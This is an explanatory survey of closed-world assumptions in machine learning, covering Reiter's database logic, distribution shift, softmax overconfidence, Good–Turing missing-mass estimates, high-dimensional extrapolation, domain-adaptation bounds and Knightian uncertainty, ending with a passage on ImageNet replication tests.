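# Closed-world assumptions in deep learning and the open environments in which models are used

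## What does it mean for deep learning to assume a closed world?

Deep learning produces software by fitting a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers (its parameters), to a large collection of examples, the training data. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all rely on it. The training data is finite and collected before the software goes into use, but the environments where people use the software keep producing things that the data left out. The closed-world assumption is that the training data already covered every category, input and goal that will matter, and that none of them will change. An open world is an environment that can produce categories, situations or goals that nobody listed in advance.

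The phrase is older than deep learning. It began in database theory, with a narrower meaning.

### From timetables to classifiers

In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) asked what a question-answering program should conclude from a missing entry. His example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, it is reasonable to conclude that the flight does not connect them. The database doesn't need to store that negative fact, because the program derives it from the failure to prove the positive one. This is the closed-world assumption in logic, under which anything not known to be true is false. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry leaves the question unanswered.

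The closed-world assumption saves a great deal of data entry. Reiter imagined a school with four teachers and three students, which makes twelve possible pairs. A table lists the four pairs in which the teacher teaches the student. Under ordinary logic, a search for teachers who do not teach student B returns nobody, because no entry states that a teacher does not teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, it returns the two teachers not listed with B. To get that answer in an open world, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts, and in a real database the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones.

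In exchange, the record must be complete. If the school has not found out whether a certain teacher teaches a certain student, the program will answer "no" without indicating that the information is missing. The rule can even produce contradictions. If a database states only that either a or b has some property, neither can be proved to have it, so the rule concludes that neither does, which contradicts the database. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a large class of databases, those built from simple if-then rules with at most one positive conclusion each.

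Machine learning first used the closed-world assumption to supply negative examples. *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (Quinlan, 1990) described FOIL, a program that learns general rules from tables of facts. It needs cases where a relation fails as well as cases where it holds, but tables seldom list the failures. FOIL usually applied Reiter's assumption and treated every unlisted combination as a negative example. In a network of nine nodes, the relation "can reach" held for 19 of the 81 ordered pairs, so FOIL used the other 62 as negative examples.

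By 2016, the term "closed-world assumption" had taken on another meaning. *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification* (Fei and Liu, 2016), which is about sorting documents by topic, applies it to classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of several categories. There it means assuming that every category in the test has already appeared in training, whereas Reiter used the term for the assumption that a fact missing from the record is false. The newer meaning is closer to a different assumption of Reiter's, that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) calls this "domain closure".

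Developers train current language models under the statistical assumption, then ask them to reason under the logical one. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) contains 320 small scenarios, such as a software service that has passed its tests but has no entry for deployment approval. Each scenario is posed under three stated rules: missing facts are unknown, missing facts are false, or missing facts are false only for the kinds of fact that the prompt declares complete. In 192 scenarios, the right answer depends on the rule. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered correctly under all three rules in 99% of these, Meta's Llama 4 Scout in only 18%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 in a little under 80%. The DeepSeek and Mistral models mostly erred by being too cautious, answering "unknown" where the prompt had declared the record complete.

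The trial left out the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but Maverick's score shows that a network trained on a fixed body of text can apply or suspend Reiter's assumption on request. Whether the training data cover the world is a separate question, and instructions in a prompt cannot change the answer. The rest of this section is about this second, statistical sense of a closed world.

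### Learning from one distribution

Suppose a developer wants a program that tells cats from dogs. She collects N photographs, x₁ to x_N, and gives each a label, y₁ to y_N. Learning theorists model these pairs of photograph and label as draws from a fixed probability distribution, P(x, y), called the training distribution. The i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption adds that every training and later test example comes from this same distribution, and that no draw influences another.

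Training then means choosing the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

In this formula, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output for photograph i, and the loss ℓ grows as the output gets worse. A common choice of loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If that probability is 90%, the loss on that photograph is about 0.1, and if it is 10%, the loss is about 2.3. An optimisation program repeatedly adjusts θ in small steps to reduce the average loss.

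The developer cares about photographs she has not collected yet, which the formula does not include. The i.i.d. assumption connects them to the photographs she has. If new photographs come from the same source, the average loss on a set she held back from training is an unbiased estimate of the average loss in use, and the estimate gets better as the set grows. *Generalization*, from the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, says that without some such assumption "we would be dead in the water". A UBC lecture illustrates this with a table of foods eaten and whether the eater fell ill. If an adversary copies the table and flips every label, a program that learned the original perfectly will be wrong on every row of the copy, and nothing in the training data could have revealed this in advance.

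Language models fit the same mould, though nobody labels anything. The developer cuts a fixed corpus of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, w₁ to w_T. The network's task at each position is to give a probability to every token that might come next, and the token that really does come next serves as the label:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ( wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁ )

The result is a learned distribution, the probabilities that the trained model assigns. It may differ from the training distribution, because the corpus is only a sample and the fit is imperfect. Developers also change it deliberately. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) describes how they follow next-token training with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores whole answers and adjusts the model towards the ones that score well. A finished chatbot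 therefore no longer simply imitates its corpus. The closed-world question still applies, because the prompts and human judgements used for feedback are also a finite collection. Xu calls a world closed when the training and test distributions agree, and warns in a footnote against confusing this with the sense used in logic.

### Categories, inputs, goal and time

A closed-world assumption can hold for one part of a problem but not for another. Zhou (2022), in *Open-environment Machine Learning*, lists what conventional studies hold fixed: the set of labels, the features that describe each example, the distribution of the data and the objective. His running example is a system that uses sensors to monitor a forest for disease, where nearly everything can change.

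The categories are closed if the list of diseases is complete, but an invasive insect new to the region can bring a disease that is not on the list. The inputs are closed if future readings will look like past ones, but sensors run out of battery, foresters install new ones, and a system built on summer readings has to work in January.

The goal is closed if the loss that the developer minimised is still the one that matters. Suppose the forest service first wants the fewest mistakes overall, but later wants the fewest missed outbreaks, however many false alarms that causes. The network would then be optimal for a goal the service no longer has. Xu's idea of an open world includes a stronger version of this, in which the tasks themselves are still undecided when the system is built.

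The closed-world assumption about time is that the developer can gather all the data, train the model once and stop. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) centres its definition of a closed world on a stationary environment and a model that stays fixed after deployment. In the forest, however, new readings keep arriving. Retraining a deep network on the new readings alone tends to erase what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Keeping every reading and retraining on all of them can come to require huge amounts of storage and computation.

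Zhou argues that simulating the changes beforehand and training on the simulations works only if people know, or can at least estimate, what will change and how, and that nobody can sample some inputs in advance.

### Shift, support and mass

Researchers call it distribution shift when the data a model is used on come from a different distribution than its training data, and they call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) divides shifts into two broad types.

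Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves their correct labels alone, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats is shown cartoons of them. Even a modest shift can greatly increase a network's error, because training minimises average error, which can be low even when the error on a rare kind of input is high. Suppose that 95% of the developer's photographs show animals by day and 5% by night, and that her finished classifier gets 2% of the daylight pictures wrong and 40% of the night ones. Its overall error is only 3.9%. In a garden camera that takes half its pictures at night, the same classifier would get 21% of pictures of the same animals wrong.

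Semantic shift occurs when a model meets categories that were absent from its training. Yang and colleagues give the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The two types of shift call for different responses. The developer would like the program to classify the cartoon cat correctly, but it should decline to classify the selfie because every available answer is wrong.

The correct answer can also change while the input stays the same, which neither type covers. Zhou calls this "concept drift", the established term. Xu gives the example of "What is the capital of China?", whose answer was once Chang'an and is now Beijing.

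Two terms from probability make these distinctions more precise. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero, and the mass of a set of outcomes is its total probability. For a fair die, the support is the numbers one to six, "five or six" has a mass of one third, and seven is outside the support. In the garden-camera example, night pictures were inside the support of the training distribution with a mass of 0.05, and the shift raised that to 0.5. If the source of the training data produced only pictures of cats and dogs, a picture of an aeroplane is outside its support. However, an outcome's absence from the sample doesn't prove that it is outside the support, since six rolls of a fair die almost always miss at least one face.

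An unfamiliar input does not guarantee a wrong answer either. No corpus contains every possible sum, as Xu points out, so a language model doing addition has to go beyond its examples, and it can still get the sum right. But when the i.i.d. assumption fails, a developer can no longer use the test score to predict how often the program will be right. It may do better or worse than she expects.

### An aeroplane among cats and dogs

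Ordinary classifiers have a closed list of categories built into their arithmetic. For each category k the network computes a raw score z_k, called a logit, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the cat-or-dog classifier is given a picture of an aeroplane, some of the features it learned will respond weakly to an edge or a grey patch. The scores might be 3.0 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog". Their exponentials are about 20.1 and 1.65, which add up to about 21.7, and dividing each by the sum gives 92% "cat" and 8% "dog". Because the probabilities must sum to one over the known categories, the classifier cannot assign any probability to the picture showing neither.

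If we subtract ten from both scores, making them −7.0 and −9.5, softmax still gives 92% "cat". Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so it discards their overall level, which might have indicated that nothing in the picture matched either animal very well. The 92% is the model's estimate of the probability that the picture shows a cat, assuming that it shows either a cat or a dog.

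A blurred photograph of a real cat, by contrast, with scores of 1.0 and 0.9, gets only 52% "cat" from softmax. A user who trusted only confident answers would discard the cat and accept the aeroplane. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) state the general lesson that being uncertain is different from being unknown, and that unknown inputs need not produce uncertain outputs. They also argue that adding a third category for "anything else" does not solve the problem. Part of the difficulty is that this category would need its own training examples, and as Zhu and colleagues note, no set of examples can cover every possible outsider.

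The support vector machine, an older type of classifier, has the same problem as softmax, according to Fei and Liu. It divides the space of possible documents with a flat boundary and assigns everything on one side to the category, however far it lies from any document in the training set. Researchers have devised many methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs, and most of them try to recover information that the final probabilities leave out.

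The same arithmetic restricts a language model less. The model's categories are tokens, which can spell "aeroplane", "neither" or "I don't know" as readily as "cat". Because an exponential is never zero, softmax gives every token some probability at every step, so every finite string of tokens is in the support of the learned distribution, although the software that picks the tokens often cuts off the least likely ones. Training determines how much probability each string gets, and a good sentence may get so little that the model would practically never produce it.

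### Stream insects and four universes

A program for counting insects shows the practical problems a closed list can cause. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, worked with entomologists who judge the health of streams by the small animals living in them. Someone catches specimens in a net and photographs them in the laboratory, and the mix of species indicates which pollutants have been in the water. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) reports that the entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (named groups such as species or genera) and that the team trained a classifier that was about 90% accurate.

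That figure holds only for insects from the 54 taxa. The world has some 76,000 species of freshwater insect, 1,200 of them in the United States, and a net also brings up leaves and rubbish. The team therefore estimated how well the program could separate the 54 taxa from everything else. A stricter acceptance threshold keeps out more insects from other species but also rejects more that belong to the 54 taxa. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of mistake are equally frequent, was about 20% in 2011. At that threshold, the program would count about 20 of every 100 insects from other species as members of the 54 taxa, and reject about 20 of every 100 insects it should have counted. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was unusable until it could handle novel species.

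He describes the problem using four nested regions. The innermost is the task, which consists of the cases that the job requires. The next is the modelled universe, which contains everything that the system's features and categories can represent. The third is the known universe, which contains what the designers know about. The outermost is the possible universe, which presumably has no bounds.

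The insect program's modelled universe covered only its task, because a network trained to tell 54 taxa apart needs only the features that separate them. The entomologists knew that thousands of other species existed, so the failure came from a gap between the modelled and the known universe, which more data and better features can narrow. Dietterich thinks that foundation models, large models trained on very broad data, nearly close this gap, though he adds that what they have learned may be unreliable. A species that no entomologist has described belongs to the possible universe, and nobody can set out to collect 100 specimens of it.

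### Where a closed world is reasonable

Zhou credits the closed-world assumption with much of the field's progress, since it turned complicated problems into ones that researchers could handle. Zhu and colleagues give handwritten digits as a case where it holds, because there are ten digits, all known in advance, and no new ones will appear. It is also safe for Reiter's timetable, because the airline decides which flights exist, so its list can be complete in a way that a list of forest diseases cannot. Closed-world assumptions tend to hold where people made the categories themselves and have the authority to keep them fixed.

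Even then, usually only the categories are closed. A program that reads digits from tax forms will encounter new pens, new scanners and unfamiliar handwriting, all of which are covariate shift. Eventually it will also receive an image of a coffee stain or a letter B written in the wrong box, and its probabilities for the ten digits will still sum to one, leaving none for "not a digit".

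## Why can a finite sample fail to cover an open environment?

How much a larger training set helps depends on why something is missing from the current one. If an event is merely rare, a larger sample from the same source will eventually include it. Data with many dimensions is harder to cover, because no realistic sample can surround every new case with familiar ones. If the source changes after the developer stops collecting, more data from the old source may not help at all. If nobody has thought of an outcome, developers won't know what data to collect for it.

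### Rare events

Suppose a company has logged a million events from a fleet of self-driving cars and sorted them into kinds, such as "cyclist runs a red light" or "mattress in the road". Assume for now that the logged and future events are all i.i.d. The log will still lack some kinds of event. Their total probability, called the missing mass, is the chance that the next event will be of a kind not in the log.

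It may seem impossible to estimate the probability of things that nobody has observed, but there is a simple way to do it. Take one event out of the log at random and pretend that it is the next to arrive. It would be new if its kind appears nowhere else in the log, which means that its kind occurred exactly once. The share of such events should therefore be close to the missing mass:

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events in the sample)

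If 20,000 kinds of event occur exactly once in a log of a million events, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass (the probability that the next event is of a kind not in the log) is about 2%. A fleet that encounters 50,000 events a day would then encounter about 1,000 events a day of kinds not in the log.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, give the algebra behind this. Let pₖ be the probability of kind k, and n the number of events. Kind k stays out of the sample with probability (1 − pₖ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

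E[Mₙ] = Σₖ pₖ (1 − pₖ)ⁿ

Kind k occurs exactly once with probability n pₖ (1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹, since any of the n events could be the one. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the expected value of the Good–Turing estimate, Gₙ:

E[Gₙ] = Σₖ pₖ (1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹ = E[Mₙ₋₁]

So the estimate is, on average, exactly right for a sample with one fewer event, and the difference is negligible in a log of a million events.

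Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes. Part of each key was a three-letter sequence that an operator picked from a book, and operators tended to pick entries that others had picked, such as those at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that he had already seen the current entry. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953. McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, proved that the missing mass is unlikely to be much larger than the estimate, whatever the underlying distribution. For the fleet's log, their formula gives 95% confidence that the missing mass is below about 2.9%.

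The estimate gives the total probability of the missing kinds but does not identify them. It also depends on how finely someone sorts the events. If the company treats every combination of weather, time of day and lorry colour as a separate kind, nearly every event will be unique and the missing mass will approach 100%. That would not mean the cars always fail, because a car that can pass a red lorry can probably pass a blue one.

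Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator can get within a small percentage of the true missing mass for every possible distribution, however large the sample. They constructed pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though the missing mass is 40% larger for one than for the other. This is compatible with McAllester and Schapire's result, which limits the absolute error, not the percentage error. The company can learn that its missing mass is below 3%, but if the true figure is around one in a million, it may be unable to tell 1.0 in a million from 1.4 in a million. The estimate can achieve a small percentage error if the company can assume that the distribution has a long tail, with a great many rare kinds.

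A long tail, however, makes the missing mass shrink slowly. If there were only 1,000 kinds of event, all equally likely, a log of 10,000 events would have a missing mass of about 0.005%. In real data, some kinds of event are often far more likely than others. Word frequencies in a text, for example, roughly follow a power law, in which the k-th most common word has a probability proportional to 1 divided by some power of k. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) worked out what such laws imply for a simple learner that memorises its examples and fails on anything new.

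If the probability of the kth most common kind is proportional to 1/k², a sample of n events will probably include roughly the first √n kinds, since their probabilities are above about 1/n. The remaining kinds have a total probability of roughly 1/√n, because the terms of 1/k² beyond some number K add up to about 1/K. A hundred times more data therefore cuts the missing mass only tenfold. Hutter's formula gives about 0.7% after 10,000 events and 0.07% after a million. If the probabilities of the rare kinds in the fleet's log fell at this rate, the company would need 100 million events to cut the missing mass from 2% to 0.2%, and its cars would still encounter about 100 events a day of kinds not in the log. If the distribution is flatter, with probabilities falling as 1/k^1.1, a hundred times more data removes only about a third of the missing mass.

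Hutter's toy learner only memorises, whereas neural networks can also generalise. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses a learner that picks up the rules from which its data are built, so it can handle new combinations. The analysis assumes that the learner acquires a rule only after seeing it often enough. If the frequency of the k-th most common rule is proportional to 1/k², the learner acquires about ten times as many rules from a hundred times more data, and still misses the rarest. It learns more from each example than the memoriser does, but in this model its error shrinks at the same slow rate.

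Some facts follow no rule that would let a model work them out from other facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example. When the researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and requested a date only if it knew it, the model gave three different wrong dates. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper's theorem implies that a base model, one trained only to predict the next token, should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

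The theorem applies to models whose probabilities roughly match those of the text they learned from. A model that always answered "I don't know" would state no false birthdays, but it would be useless as a model of text. *Innovation* (2026) defines the missing mass in terms of the source of the documents and the corpus, and the hallucination rate in terms of the probabilities the trained model assigns. A gap in the data therefore need not lead to a false statement if later training teaches the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases.

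### Too many dimensions to surround

A new input with no exact match in the training data might still lie between familiar ones. An estimate for a 15-degree day seems safer if the data include days at 10 and 20 degrees. Mathematicians define "between" using the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the data points. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Researchers often call a prediction interpolation if the new input is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside, and many have assumed that neural networks work well because they interpolate.

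Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in data with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 independent measurements describe each picture, and that there are 1,000 training pictures. A new picture has about a 0.2% chance of falling outside the training range on any one measurement, so it has only about a 14% chance of staying within the range on all 1,000. Falling outside the range on even one measurement puts the picture outside the hull, because a weighted average can't be higher than the largest number that goes into it or lower than the smallest.

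Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, studied points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. They found that as d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the sample's convex hull goes to one if the sample is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if it is smaller. This threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and about 10^115 for 784, the number of pixels in a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit. The reason, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also points out, is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional object is close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius contains over 99% of the volume.

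Real images are far from evenly spread, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested the standard collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (over a million larger photographs). They started with a few pixels from the centre of each image. As they added more, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially, and it was negligible long before they reached the full image.

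The problem persists inside a trained network, which converts each image into a shorter list of more meaningful numbers. The team tested ResNet-18, an image network that produces 512 such numbers. When they used ten of these numbers, picked at random, 90% of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull. With 20 numbers it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. The problem also persists when the data vary in only a few ways. In a simulation, all the points lay on a one-dimensional curve that bent through many dimensions, and the sample still had to grow exponentially with the number of those dimensions.

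Networks still classify most of these test images correctly. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will be right. The common claim that neural networks can only interpolate is therefore false if "interpolate" has this geometric meaning. But the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the result doesn't show that networks can handle any input. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that test images fall outside the hull, and describes the extent of the extrapolation as significant yet limited.

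The convex hull of the training set also differs from the support of the training distribution. The pixel-by-pixel average of a training photograph of a cat and one of a dog is inside the hull, but a camera pointed at pets would almost never produce such an image. An ordinary new photograph of a cat is almost certainly outside the hull, even though it is the type of picture the training distribution produces. Whether an input is "out-of-distribution" therefore depends on where it came from and cannot be determined from the geometry of the sample.

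In high dimensions, the training data never determine the answer by surrounding a new input, so the network has to rely on patterns it learned in training. High dimension alone doesn't make it fail, but those patterns may not hold when inputs come from a different source.

### When the source changes

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result about moving a classifier to a new source of data. One of their examples is a spam filter that a company trains on the mail of its existing users, the source domain, and then gives to a new user, whose mail is the target domain. The new user's mail has different topics and senders. Let h be the trained filter. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on the new user's mail, ε_T(h), satisfies

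ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂(U_S, U_T) + 4 √[ (2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′ ] + λ

The terms on the right are as follows.

- ε_S(h) is the filter's error rate on the existing users' mail.
- d̂(U_S, U_T) measures how different the two sorts of mail are for this family of filters. Take any two filters from the family, and find how often they disagree about the old mail and how often about the new. Half of d̂ is the largest gap between those two rates for any such pair.
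- The square-root term is an allowance for having estimated d̂ from samples, with m′ unlabelled messages from each domain. It grows with d, the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of messages that the family of filters can label in every possible way.
- λ is the error rate on the old mail plus the error rate on the new mail, for whichever single filter in the family makes this sum smallest.

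The proof compares h with that best joint filter, h*. On the new mail, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the new mail exceeds their rate on the old mail by at most ½ d̂ plus the sampling allowance. On the old mail, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Suppose the filter gets 3% of the old mail wrong, the largest gap in disagreement is 10 percentage points, the sampling allowance is 2 points and λ is 2%. The new user can then expect at most 17% errors. For a large neural network with a VC dimension of a million, ten million messages from each domain still give a sampling allowance of about 730%. The resulting limit is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

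The company needs messages from the new user to estimate d̂. To estimate λ, it also needs to know which of those messages are spam, but usually it just assumes that some filter would work well for everybody. If it doesn't know who the next user will be, it can't calculate either term. It would have to assume the worst value for both, which leaves an upper bound of 100% on the error rate.

The λ term matters even when the inputs are identical. Flipping every label in the UBC lecture's table leaves the inputs unchanged, so d̂ is zero. But any program's error rates on the original and flipped tables add up to 100%, so λ is 100%.

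A model can still work well in a new domain when the bound on its error is high. Two filters may disagree about much of the new mail even though the one the company chose handles it well, so researchers have to measure how much accuracy models lose in practice. The theorem is most useful once the new domain is known. For instance, when the new user has marked a few messages as spam, the company can train on a weighted mixture of old and new mail, and Ben-David and colleagues show how to choose the weights.

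### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Good–Turing requires a stable source, and Ben-David's bound requires samples from the new domain. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described situations where people have neither. He used "risk" for cases where people can measure the probabilities of the outcomes, and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty, and it often arises because nobody has thought of the outcome at all. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) borrows an example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before someone invented the wheel, nobody could have discussed the probability of its invention, because describing the wheel would have amounted to inventing it.

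Machine-learning researchers often use the term more loosely. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) treats it as another name for any uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, and discusses methods that replace a single probability distribution with more general descriptions, such as a set of possible distributions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that uses such a set to play a game with two levers. Lever 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process resets both probabilities at every step, so past payouts don't help predict the next one. The agent maximises its worst case, so it keeps choosing lever 2 even if lever 1 has been paying out more often.

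That is a sensible way to act without exact probabilities, but somebody still had to list the levers, the payouts and the ranges, and nobody can do that for an outcome they have not thought of.

Lehman and colleagues argue that machine learning largely overlooks robustness to this harder case, meaning the ability to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations that nobody could have foreseen. They mainly criticize reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, according to probabilities that never change. Lehman and colleagues find several closed-world assumptions in the way researchers usually apply this model.

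The most obvious is that the environment in use is the same as the one in training. Another concerns time. The agent usually maximises a discounted sum of rewards,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ is a number slightly below one. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps further on counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps further on for about 0.004%. A disaster that far ahead has almost no influence on what the agent learns.

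Training also usually consists of separate episodes that each start afresh. A robot can therefore gain a little speed in training by wearing out its motors, because the next episode begins with a new robot, but in use it keeps the worn motors. The standard aim is also to maximize average reward, which gives an agent no reason to prefer a taxi that takes 40 minutes give or take 5 over one that takes 40 minutes give or take 20. Nor does the average show whether many copies of one agent will fail together. If a company deploys hundreds of self-driving cars that share a weakness, they may all fail on the same day in the same rare weather.

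Researchers have relaxed most of these assumptions in versions of the model where agents see only part of their environment, where rewards are not precisely known, or where agents train on many tasks so that they can learn new ones quickly. Lehman and colleagues reply that nearly all of these versions require a person to specify in advance what might vary and by how much. For example, training on many tasks replaces a fixed distribution of situations with a fixed distribution of tasks, and a person still has to choose the tasks.

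Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect a wide range of problems, add any others they can imagine, train one agent on them all, and release it in the hope that it will generalise to the problems they missed. The alternative, "diversify-and-filter", is to keep producing many different solutions and let later, unforeseen problems eliminate the ones that fail. They think evolution, markets and science largely work this way. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and spread rapidly in waters their ancestors had never lived in. By contrast, Lehman and colleagues think it very ambitious to train a self-driving car only on American roads and then expect it to drive in Britain.

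They attribute evolution's success to four conditions acting together. Lineages have to persist with no time limit, organisms keep diversifying, each species' adaptations create new problems for the others, and almost any part of an organism can change, including how it learns. These conditions produce robust survivors but also many failures, including the trilobites, which died out after flourishing for over 200 million years.

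A car maker can hardly use real collisions to choose between its designs. Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different agents in simulation and discarding those that fail on unusual test cases written by people or language models. But someone still has to imagine those cases, so the method depends partly on the anticipation it was supposed to replace.

### Can generalisation do without foresight?

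The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, holding that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". If he was right, unforeseen outcomes pose no special problem for an agent with good probabilities. Lehman and colleagues answer that a caveman, who lacked even the concept of a computer, had no basis for estimating the year someone would invent the graphics chip. A neural network will produce a probability for any input, but there is no theoretical reason to trust that probability when the input is far from the training data.

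Part of Friedman's position still holds. People can give a probability to "something I haven't thought of" without describing it, and the Good–Turing method can estimate that probability from data if the source is stable. But the probability alone isn't enough to decide what to do. A driver who knows there is a 2% chance of something new still doesn't know whether to brake or swerve.

A more promising reply is that Knight's distinction is valid but probably matters little in practice. An agent can handle a situation it did not foresee if what it learned elsewhere carries over. Language models add numbers they have never seen together, and image networks correctly classify pictures outside the convex hull of their training data. The zebra mussel arguably supports this reply too. Evolution has no foresight, as Lehman and colleagues stress, so the mussel succeeded in the Great Lakes because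 traits shaped by past conditions happened to work there.

Lehman and colleagues think that generalisation is not enough, and give the example of an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. The agent then finds an unknown species whose measurements resemble those of edible ones. Its network will probably classify the mushroom as edible, but the sensible choice is to leave it alone, because the species is new and a mistake could be fatal.

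This is a good objection to generalising from cap measurements. It is weaker against an agent that has learned a broader generalisation, such as never eating a mushroom it cannot identify. Language models are trained on a lot of advice like this, and Lehman and colleagues accept that such text, and the human reasoning in it, may help. They doubt that it will be enough, because a model can reason at length without detecting that its situation is new.

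They also concede that foundation models have shown how much of language-based behaviour a system can learn from very broad data, even with closed-world training methods. One of their examples of a remaining weakness is ARC, a set of puzzles designed to require skills that are rare in training data. They add that ARC had stymied language models "until recently", because OpenAI's o3 model had just achieved a breakthrough score. Such an example can show what models could not do at a given date, but it is poor evidence that the closed-world formalism was the cause.

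The Good–Turing identity, the hull theorem and Ben-David's bound are proved, given their assumptions. By definition, a model with a fixed list of states has no place for a state that nobody listed. Lehman and colleagues' claim that this omission explains why trained systems are fragile is a hypothesis. They support it with examples and a comparison with evolution, but report no experiment that tests it. The mathematics shows only that agents have no guarantee outside the conditions they trained in, though they may still do well there. Lehman and colleagues do not claim that machines are incapable of this robustness, since they think nothing in principle stops developers from adopting diversify-and-filter.

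They even suspect that nobody can fully formalise the problem, because measuring robustness to the unforeseeable seems to require foreseeing it. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) formalises part of the problem. In its version of the Markov decision process, the agent starts with an incomplete list of states and adds new ones as it encounters them, giving each an uninformative starting value. The paper proves a limit on the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy, that is competitive with the limits for methods that never face unknown states. The result covers learning about a new state over repeated episodes after the agent has reached it, but not cases where the agent has to choose well the first time, as with an unknown and possibly deadly mushroom.

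## How do trained models fail when conditions change?

No theorem guarantees how well a model will work outside the conditions it trained in, so researchers have to test it. They can repeat the original data collection and check whether the model scores as well on the new data, which shows how much a score depends on details that nobody meant to change. They can also leave whole hospitals, cameras or regions out of the training data and test on those. This is closer to real use, but two hospitals differ in many ways at once, so researchers can rarely tell what caused a drop in accuracy. To isolate one cause, they can delete specific data from the training set, retrain the model from scratch and see what it can no longer do. Retraining is expensive, and the test still takes place in a laboratory. Some failures appear only in use, when a system works among people and other copies of itself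 and researchers have no control group for comparison.

### Building the same test twice

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They drew new photographs from the same sources as the originals and followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they used only pictures uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Every classifier scored lower on the new tests, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Scores should have been about the same if the new sets had reproduced the original distribution exactly.

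Bad luck in the choice of pictures can't explain this, because with 10,000 new ImageNet pictures chance would move a score by only about one point. A more worrying possibility was that researchers had spent a decade adjusting their models to the old test pictures. In that case the newest models, which had had the most adjustment, should have lost the most. They lost the least. On CIFAR-10, with accuracy in per cent, the scores followed

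new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

so each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.7 points on the new one. An early network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best one fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%.

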